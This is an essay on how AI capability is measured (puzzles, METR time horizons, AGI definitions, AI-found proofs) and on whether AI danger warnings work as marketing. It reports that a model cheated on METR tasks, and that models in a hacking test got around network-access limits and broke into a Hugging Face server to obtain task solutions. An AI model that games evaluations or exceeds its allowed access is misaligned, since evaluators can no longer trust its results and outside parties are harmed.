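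One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, shows why that conclusion is hard to draw. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The method is the same for any number of disks. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time would finish the 5-disk puzzle in 97% of attempts, the 10-disk puzzle in 36%, and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. These figures come from the p^L equation in the dispute over metrics, which now counts against the sceptics.

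*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised two further problems. A full list of moves for the largest puzzles was too long for a model's answer, and the automatic grading did not distinguish a model that ran out of room from one that did not know how to solve the puzzle. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. Under the rules, six pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but models still scored zero for not solving these puzzles. The reply recommended accepting other kinds of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves.

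The impossible puzzles are a mistake, and results on them should not count. The objection about length holds only for the largest towers. A solution of 1,023 moves, at perhaps ten tokens a move, takes about 10,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can produce. Accumulated errors are a likely explanation for failures at that size. Those errors matter to anyone who needs a thousand correct steps in a row from a model without tools, but they are poor evidence that the model can't work out the steps.

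### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

By late 2026 there were few text puzzles left that people could solve and leading models could not. Sceptics had for some time relied on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its page used to report that people, at 83.7%, beat every model, the best of which had reached 81.9%. That sentence has now been struck out. The human figure came from only nine participants, so the 1.8-point gap was always weak evidence that people did better.

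To test consistency, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 elementary prompts for *Humanity's First Exam*. The prompts come in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One task is to count how many mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

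The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a group of prompt variants only if the model answered every variant correctly on every try, the five averaged 86%. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, so for the leading models the stricter score mostly made a small existing weakness visible. The contrast is more informative among the weaker models. One of them could do almost everything in the exam but very little of it reliably. Like every model in the comparison, it scored at least 98.5% when any success among several attempts counted, but it was consistently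 right on only 18.6% of the groups.

The failure rates also come from an unusual set of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. Models presumably make fewer mistakes on easy questions not selected this way. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

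When GPT-4 solved an Olympiad problem, an observer could not infer that it could also add. That inference is much safer for the leading models of 2026, at least in text, but still less safe than it would be for a person. For work that nobody will check, a 97% success rate may be too low.

### Three definitions and one uneven profile

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Of the available definitions, this is the easiest to measure. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of human test results by grouping abilities that tend to vary together. Each of ten areas is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

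| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The theory has the advantage of predating the models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without openly revising it, so a system can't pass by excelling only in the areas that suit it. But the definition leaves out the ability to act independently and does not state whether a system may rely on careful prompting.

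Adding up the points causes more problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat intelligence as a checklist. A system could score 90 by being perfect in nine areas yet remember nothing from one day to the next, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. This is a practical worry, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also points out that an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The obvious alternative, multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, seems no better, because it gives GPT-5 zero, the same score as a system that can do nothing.

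In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's scheme, which uses grades instead of a single threshold. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The tasks include what the paper calls metacognitive ones, such as planning and judging one's own work. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that even the paper's 2025 update places current systems at "emerging". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, so he evidently means one of the higher grades.

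Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February, concluded that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, according to the extract in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The four scholars work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, largely approves of their argument and summarises their standard as breadth and depth, without requiring perfection or universality.

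GPT-5's profile is a convenient test case for all three. The last column is for a hypothetical GPT-5 with perfect long-term memory and no other changes.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on GPT-5's profile | With a perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | For "competent", the level of a median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks | "Emerging" | Probably still "emerging", because vision and working memory are weak |
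| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in all ten areas | 57%, not AGI | 73%, not AGI |
| Chen and colleagues | Considerable breadth and depth | Generally intelligent | No change |

These verdicts differ even though nobody disputes the profile. Chen and colleagues have a fair case against requiring a perfect score in every area. A person with severe amnesia can't store new memories either, and few people would say that person lacks general intelligence. Their standard is less useful for measuring progress, because a system that already meets it can improve enormously without changing the verdict.

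Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI so that current systems qualify. He has a point, since the other two definitions are both stricter. He also argues that success at individual tasks, including some open problems in mathematics, is not enough evidence of general intelligence, and that people who think it is are mistaking ever better statistical approximation for intelligence. That was a sound reply to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, whose evidence included a unicorn drawn by GPT-4. As the list of tasks grows, the argument becomes harder to assess unless the person making it states which tasks would be enough.

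For judging danger, a system's individual abilities are more useful to know than whether it is labeled AGI. A system that programs very well but remembers nothing from one day to the next could still find a security flaw within a day.

### Measuring ability in hours

The evaluation organisation METR avoids the word "general" and asks how long a task a model can finish. This is the measure behind Bengio and colleagues' finding that the length of software task that AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

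1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

If t is the human time and h the 50% horizon, a curve of this kind has the form

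chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only 3. At the start of 2026 the best published figures were about five hours at 50% and half an hour at 80%, so a headline that omits the success rate can be out by a factor of ten.

The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model also does not have an even chance of completing every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

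Growth has if anything been faster than the long-run trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers anything from almost no improvement on Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold one.

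The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added a notice that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *METR Benchmarking* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks in June. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

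In November METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

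#### Objections to the measure

One statistical objection is that a time horizon treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A new model that is only slightly better than the last can pass through this range in one release and appear to have improved a lot, much as the choice of metric produced some of the jumps of 2022. The finding also makes growth beyond 30 minutes more impressive than it looks on the graph.

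The choice of tasks is a larger problem. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all are self-contained and can be graded by a computer. METR acknowledges that most jobs are messier, that its agents did worse on the messier tasks it tried, and that their success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The professionals timed for comparison were also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would finish a "two-hour task" faster.

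Evidence from workplaces fits these warnings. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI ability. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared projected METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the companies' tasks were not METR's tasks and the projections use scores on other benchmarks to extend METR's results to models for which it may have had no firm measurement. The ratios are stronger evidence against extrapolating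 the graph to a date for superintelligence than against the graph itself.

METR's measure has some construct validity for well-specified technical work, but not for whole jobs. It may still be a decent guide to the rate of change, since METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels.

### Proofs that nobody could have leaked

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tests with known answers. In November 2026, AI systems produced results that involved neither a test nor a known answer.

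The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof found with Claude and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. Alpöge has said he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic also published, gave a related result but could not settle the hypothesis.

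No person can read all 17 million lines of the proof, so confidence in it depends on the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

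A reader might suspect that the AI had found a bug in the checker instead of a Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that Lean's developers had worried about this earlier in the year, when AI models became very good at finding such bugs. Breitner had just built con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

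Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps. The conjecture states that no method based on addition and multiplication can reduce this to a fixed power of n.

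According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A fixed power n^k is the same as exp(k × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, the permanent outgrows every power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but enough to prove the conjecture. Both proofs come with Lean versions. The more famous conjecture P ≠ NP, for which mathematicians had regarded this one as a warm-up, remains open. Aaronson also mentions a new algorithm for a decades-old problem about networks, finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point. Its three human authors wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual input from them.

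AI proofs of previously unproved statements are the best evidence in this debate that AI systems can reason their way to something new. Contamination cannot explain them, because no earlier proof existed to leak into the training data. A generous metric cannot explain them either, because a proof is either valid or not, and mathematicians had formulated the statements long before AI systems proved them.

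The proofs are weaker evidence on other points. They don't show that mathematical ability arrived suddenly, because a proof is an all-or-nothing result, and such measures can make steady improvement look abrupt. Claude's earlier partial result suggests that some of the ability built up in stages. Outsiders also can't calculate the success rate, because they don't know how many conjectures the companies tried. And mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can immediately check whether a proof is valid, while there is no comparable way to check whether a model has chosen a good research question.

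### Which sceptical predictions failed

The proofs of November 2026 refuted the idea that language models can only rearrange what they have read, at least for the systems that companies now build around them. The proofs also meet the test for new knowledge that Bubeck had set.

The "fundamental limitations" reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* fared little better as a forecast. A system has now completed 17 million lines of checked reasoning, so a few thousand moves of a children's puzzle did not mark the limit of what such systems can do. The system had help that Apple's researchers withheld, including software that catches each mistake. Their finding that unaided models fail on long sequences may well still hold, but users seldom have a reason to withhold that help.

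In 2024, Bubeck and McCoy debated whether the scaling methods of that time would be enough to resolve major open conjectures. The outcome is harder to judge. Proofs of two such conjectures appeared within two years, but by then developers were using much more reinforcement learning, so either side could claim to have been right.

Predictions that AI abilities would be uneven have held up much better. Models that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis still sometimes miscount coffee mugs. Critics who said that high exam scores would not translate into job performance can cite Epoch's results. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who had questioned GPT-4's exam scores with Arvind Narayanan in 2023, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

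The proofs do not count against Marcus's forecast that large language models will probably never deliver the promised revolution, because he had already said that solving open problems in mathematics was not enough. The judgement tasks are a fairer test of it. Evidence against his forecast would include METR's staff adopting an evaluation that a model had designed, or a model doing Epoch's work to the standard of its employees.

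## The charge that danger warnings advertise the product

A sceptic can accept all of a company's reported scores and still object to how people talk about its product. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued that many critics of new technologies accepted and repeated companies' claims about what their products could do, and objected only to the consequences. He called this habit "criti-hype" and defined it as criticism "that both feeds and feeds on hype".

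Vinsel was writing about academics, journalists and film-makers, many of them hostile to the companies they criticised. Other writers have since applied his term to AI companies whose executives and researchers warn that their own products could kill everyone. The two charges need different evidence. A critic who repeats a company's claims has failed to check them. A company that issues a warning may know more than any outsider, but it also has something to sell.

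### Borrowed claims about persuasion

Two of Vinsel's examples concerned the power of social media and online advertising. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff described how companies such as Google and Facebook record what people do, predict what they will do next and sell the predictions to advertisers. She argued that the companies had moved from predicting behaviour to shaping it. The 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* makes a similar case through interviews with former technology employees. In its acted scenes, one actor plays three versions of an app's software, working a control panel to keep a teenager looking at his phone.

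Vinsel objected that Zuboff and the film-makers had accepted the companies' own claims about how well their software can steer people, though he did not think the companies harmless. A firm that sells advertising has a strong incentive to tell advertisers that its software changes what people buy. If a critic repeats this to the public and calls it terrifying, the firm gains an endorsement from someone with no apparent reason to flatter it, even though nobody has checked the claim.

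He also thought that effort was being misdirected. He borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" to describe problems that people would be lucky to have instead of their present ones. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post on the website of an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, summarises a 2024 essay in which he returned to the subject. He complained that academics who publicly deplore the injustices of technology often go on to study the latest "emerging" inventions, which few people use and which are not yet hurting anyone.

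Researchers have run experiments to test whether chatbots can steer people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. Their chatbot argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21.

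*The Social Dilemma* was about hidden, gradual influence, which had almost no effect in the second experiment. But open argument worked very well, so it would also have been wrong to dismiss all machine persuasion as sales talk. Neither study directly tests Zuboff's claim, which was about advertisements and news feeds, where companies influence people by choosing what they see. Even a strong result for covert persuasion would not have answered Vinsel's complaint that critics in 2019 and 2020 had treated the companies' claims as established before anyone had this evidence.

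### From critics to companies

Vice devoted a podcast episode to Vinsel's essay and talk of AI doom, and admitted in the introduction that its technology desk was often fond of criti-hype. It also extended the idea from critics to sellers, saying that social media, genetics and AI could ruin everyone, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the most influential early use of the argument against AI risk, though without Vinsel's word. They were replying to the pause letter, which had cited their "Stochastic Parrots" paper. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as systems for telling real images and text from synthetic ones, and had proposed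 some of them in 2021. But they wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", which they said steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

They also had a different account of where harm comes from. According to the summary accompanying *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the harms of "so-called AI" are already occurring and result from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. On this view, regulators should therefore focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions, and talk of what a future system might decide to do draws attention away from the people making decisions now.

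Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". Major donors to FLI, the Future of Life Institute, included Elon Musk's foundation. Mitchell added that ignoring harms already happening was a privilege that some people did not have.

The pause letter fits Vinsel's original complaint better than the later charge of advertising. It repeats OpenAI's and Microsoft's descriptions of GPT-4, but it also calls for a stop to training more powerful systems, which people hoping to sell those systems would be unlikely to request.

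Two months later, leaders of companies selling AI also warned of its dangers. On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran two of the companies building the most advanced models. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, although he had just left Google and no longer worked in the industry.

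In an editorial that June, the journal Nature responded that talk of AI destroying humanity served technology companies' agenda and hindered regulation of present harms. Critics within the industry included Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, who called the debate about extinction a distraction, according to Fortune (2023). Gomez also had models to sell and might have lost business if governments had restricted them. A commercial interest can lead one executive to play up a danger and another to play it down, so its presence alone doesn't show which effect it has had.

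Bender and Hanna turned these objections into a general theory in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who fear it will destroy the world make the same mistake of treating the technology as immensely powerful and its arrival as inevitable, and that both groups therefore help to sell it. Bender and Hanna advise readers to ask what a particular system does, who benefits from it and whose work it is supposed to replace.

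Those are good questions to ask about any product. The theory is less convincing about the people who fear AI, many of whom deny that it is inevitable and campaign to stop it. Two groups can also share a belief because it is true. An oil company and an environmental group may agree about how much oil lies under a seabed, and their agreement does not suggest that the estimate is wrong.

### A resignation and a planned share sale

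The dispute reached its largest audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon announced on X on September 8 that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that people inside and outside the industry had already raised similar fears about AI escaping human control.

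Evan Hubinger then supported him publicly. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which, according to Franzen, he called on laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

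Researchers had exchanged such estimates for years, calling them "p(doom)", for probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered the habit, and reports figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Lawmakers and investors began to ask why companies were racing to build something their own staff thought could kill everyone.

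Many critics suspected a commercial motive because both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering going public. Coxon had expected this reaction. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The British writer Richard Seymour was not persuaded that this settled the matter. In his Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he applied Vinsel's term to both Coxon and Hubinger. In a reprint of the essay, *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), he remarked that such claims had not hurt the companies' valuations, with Anthropic's at $965 billion. The science writer Philip Ball made a similar complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

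Seymour's own account complicates that idea. He traces the theory to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and notes that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, seven years before it released ChatGPT. At the time, Elon Musk was warning that AI could make humanity extinct. The industry therefore did not invent the story to sell chatbots, but the story may have been useful from the beginning because it gave rich people a reason to fund a new laboratory.

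The news site Zeteo published an essay from each side. Nate Soares runs a small non-profit institute that studies the danger and co-wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argues that if anyone builds AI smarter than people with anything like current methods, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, replies in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that the companies are not the most trustworthy sources on where their technology is heading. Marx thinks that stories about AI systems escaping control attract press coverage and impress investors, while the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat.

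The charge of advertising fits Soares poorly, since he is selling a book, not AI. He could be guilty of criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense if he had taken the companies' forecasts on trust, but his institute was warning about superintelligence long before the present companies existed. The companies are more likely to have borrowed from people like him than he is to have borrowed from them.

### Why the charge does not need bad faith

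Seymour writes that he does not doubt Coxon's and Hubinger's good faith, a concession that strengthens his argument. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, also treats the warners' motives as irrelevant. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not".

Selection can produce this effect without any deceit. Researchers who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. Investors prefer founders with large ambitions, and journalists quote the most dramatic forecasts. The public may then hear mostly from people who sincerely think AI is extraordinarily powerful.

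Seymour describes a more specific way sincere fear can help a company. People ask why anyone would keep building a technology that they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The answer, in his words, is that "the risk is the justification", because if careful people do not build it, careless people will. The greater the danger seems, the more important it becomes that the careful company has money, computers and talented staff, so an employee who believes this argument can still be making the company's case to investors.

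That account fits Amodei and Hubinger much better than it fits Coxon, who said that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He also gave up Anthropic shares to say so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left the company after four months, two months before he would have received any of them. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could benefit from a general rise in the value of AI companies.

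The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, and they count against any suggestion that he was trying to enrich himself. They don't answer Seymour's argument, because Anthropic could gain from his warning whether or not he did. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also defended Coxon's character against false stories circulating online. Marcus rejected the extinction scenario but valued the posts as testimony about what people at the two companies were thinking. He wrote that some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative, and some was outside Coxon's expertise.

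### The charge as an argument

Motives aside, the charge rests on four claims.

1. Warnings of catastrophe ascribe great power to the product.
2. A reputation for great power raises the product's value or its makers' influence.
3. Evidence that the product has this power, or soon will, is missing.
4. The warnings draw attention away from the harm that AI is already doing.

If the first two claims are true, a warning works as an advertisement. If the third is also true, the advertisement is misleading, and the fourth is the reason the public should mind. A critic who establishes only the first two has shown that companies benefit from a warning, but the warning may still be accurate.

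Coxon's posts plainly make AI sound powerful, as an advertisement would. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". But he was describing what the systems would soon become. That matters more to investors, who pay for what a company may sell in ten years, than to a customer who wants to know whether a chatbot can do this week's accounts.

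Other warnings ascribe much less power to AI. Marcus argued in 2023 that GPT-4 was dangerous partly because it was unreliable, which is not a selling point. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people than about AI killing everyone, and a government does not need a superhuman system to do that. The first premise therefore applies to warnings about superintelligence but not to many other warnings about what people also call AI risk.

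### Does fear sell?

Commentators disagree about the second premise. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, thinks talking up the danger has "worked brilliantly" for technology leaders. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the industry to a company with a microwave oven that nobody would buy because, although it cooks perfectly, it paralyses its owners and may well kill them.

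Noah Smith is thinking of customers and Parmy Olson of the industry as a whole, and a warning could put off the first while attracting investors. Extinction has a peculiar effect on an investor's calculation. Suppose the chance of extinction is q. If humanity survives, a share in an AI company will be worth S, and the same money kept in cash will be worth C. If humanity does not survive, both are worth nothing. The share is then the better choice on average when

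(1 − q) × S > (1 − q) × C

The factor (1 − q) cancels, leaving S > C. Whether the risk is 10% or 50%, a purely selfish investor should buy if the share will be worth more than cash in the case where people survive. A warning that raises q therefore does not make the share less attractive than cash, and the accompanying claim that the product is enormously powerful may raise S.

The calculation changes if the warning leads to a moratorium, a lawsuit or a boycott, any of which would lower S in worlds where everyone survives. On this reasoning, warnings raise a company's value only as long as people believe them enough to invest but not enough to restrict the product. The calculation also differs for disasters short of extinction, because the company would still exist to pay for the damage.

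Seymour's evidence from valuations cannot settle whether danger warnings help AI companies. Anthropic's valuation rose while its staff issued warnings, but its models were also improving, and the company might have been worth more without the warnings. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September 2026, so there was no daily share price from which to judge how investors reacted to Coxon's post.

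Companies' advertisements are more informative. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In them, companies offered help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Serazio thinks that the doomsday talk supports these modest promises, because a system powerful enough to destroy civilisation should also be able to answer emails. That may be true, but companies seem to prefer to present AI to customers as a friendly assistant rather than a terrifying one.

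Coxon's account of his colleagues also weakens the charge. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible, while expressing fear in private. If stronger warnings always raised a company's value, they would have reason to sound more alarmed in public. Amodei's public essay about the internet, however, was not restrained.

The charge also assumes that warnings give a company influence. A company that defines the danger may help write the rules against it, perhaps rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. Two weeks before signing the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should require licences for the most powerful models. People who sincerely fear AI could support such a rule, and so could an established company that wanted fewer competitors.

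But warnings also give the companies' opponents a reason to challenge their power, and a warning that does so is a poor advertisement, whatever its purpose. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the claim of danger to question why private firms should have so much power over the human future. Jacobin published Seymour's essay, but its *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argues the opposite case, that AI poses major threats to jobs and security and that people can manage them only by taking on the industry's concentrated power.

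### The claim that the power is missing

Vinsel's essay was strongest on the third premise, where he asked whether the products worked as described. Critics of AI had good reason to ask the same in 2023, when Microsoft announced sparks of general intelligence in a model that could not reliably add. The objection is much weaker against claims about present abilities in late 2026, after AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That proof does not settle whether AI will cause extinction, because a system can be extraordinary at mathematics without being able or inclined to kill anyone. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about an unprecedented event, so it cannot be checked against a record of similar cases.

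Seymour's own example shows how easily the question of power gets confused with a question about intentions. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face reported that someone had broken into its internal datasets. OpenAI then admitted that its models had done it during ExploitGym, a test of their hacking skills for which it had relaxed their usual restrictions. The models had worked out that a Hugging Face server held the solutions to their tasks, so they got around the limits on their network access and broke in.

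News reports described AI "going rogue", but Seymour objects that this did not happen. OpenAI had combined the models with software built for hacking and given them hacking tasks, so the models did what the system was designed to do. He blames OpenAI for setting up the test carelessly while competing with Anthropic, and suspects the company was not unhappy with the publicity.

He is right that the incident is poor evidence of a machine with plans of its own, but OpenAI had not asked the models to attack Hugging Face and had limited their network access. More importantly, the break-in was real, and Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI explained it. It is evidence that the models could find a way into another company's server, which is a dangerous ability even if people are entirely responsible for its use.

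Seymour's deeper objection is that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, the model is a fixed function, and researchers who say it "wants" to avoid being switched off are describing a regular pattern in its output. He argues that criti-hype depends on treating this "want" as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as gathering resources or hiding from the model's makers.

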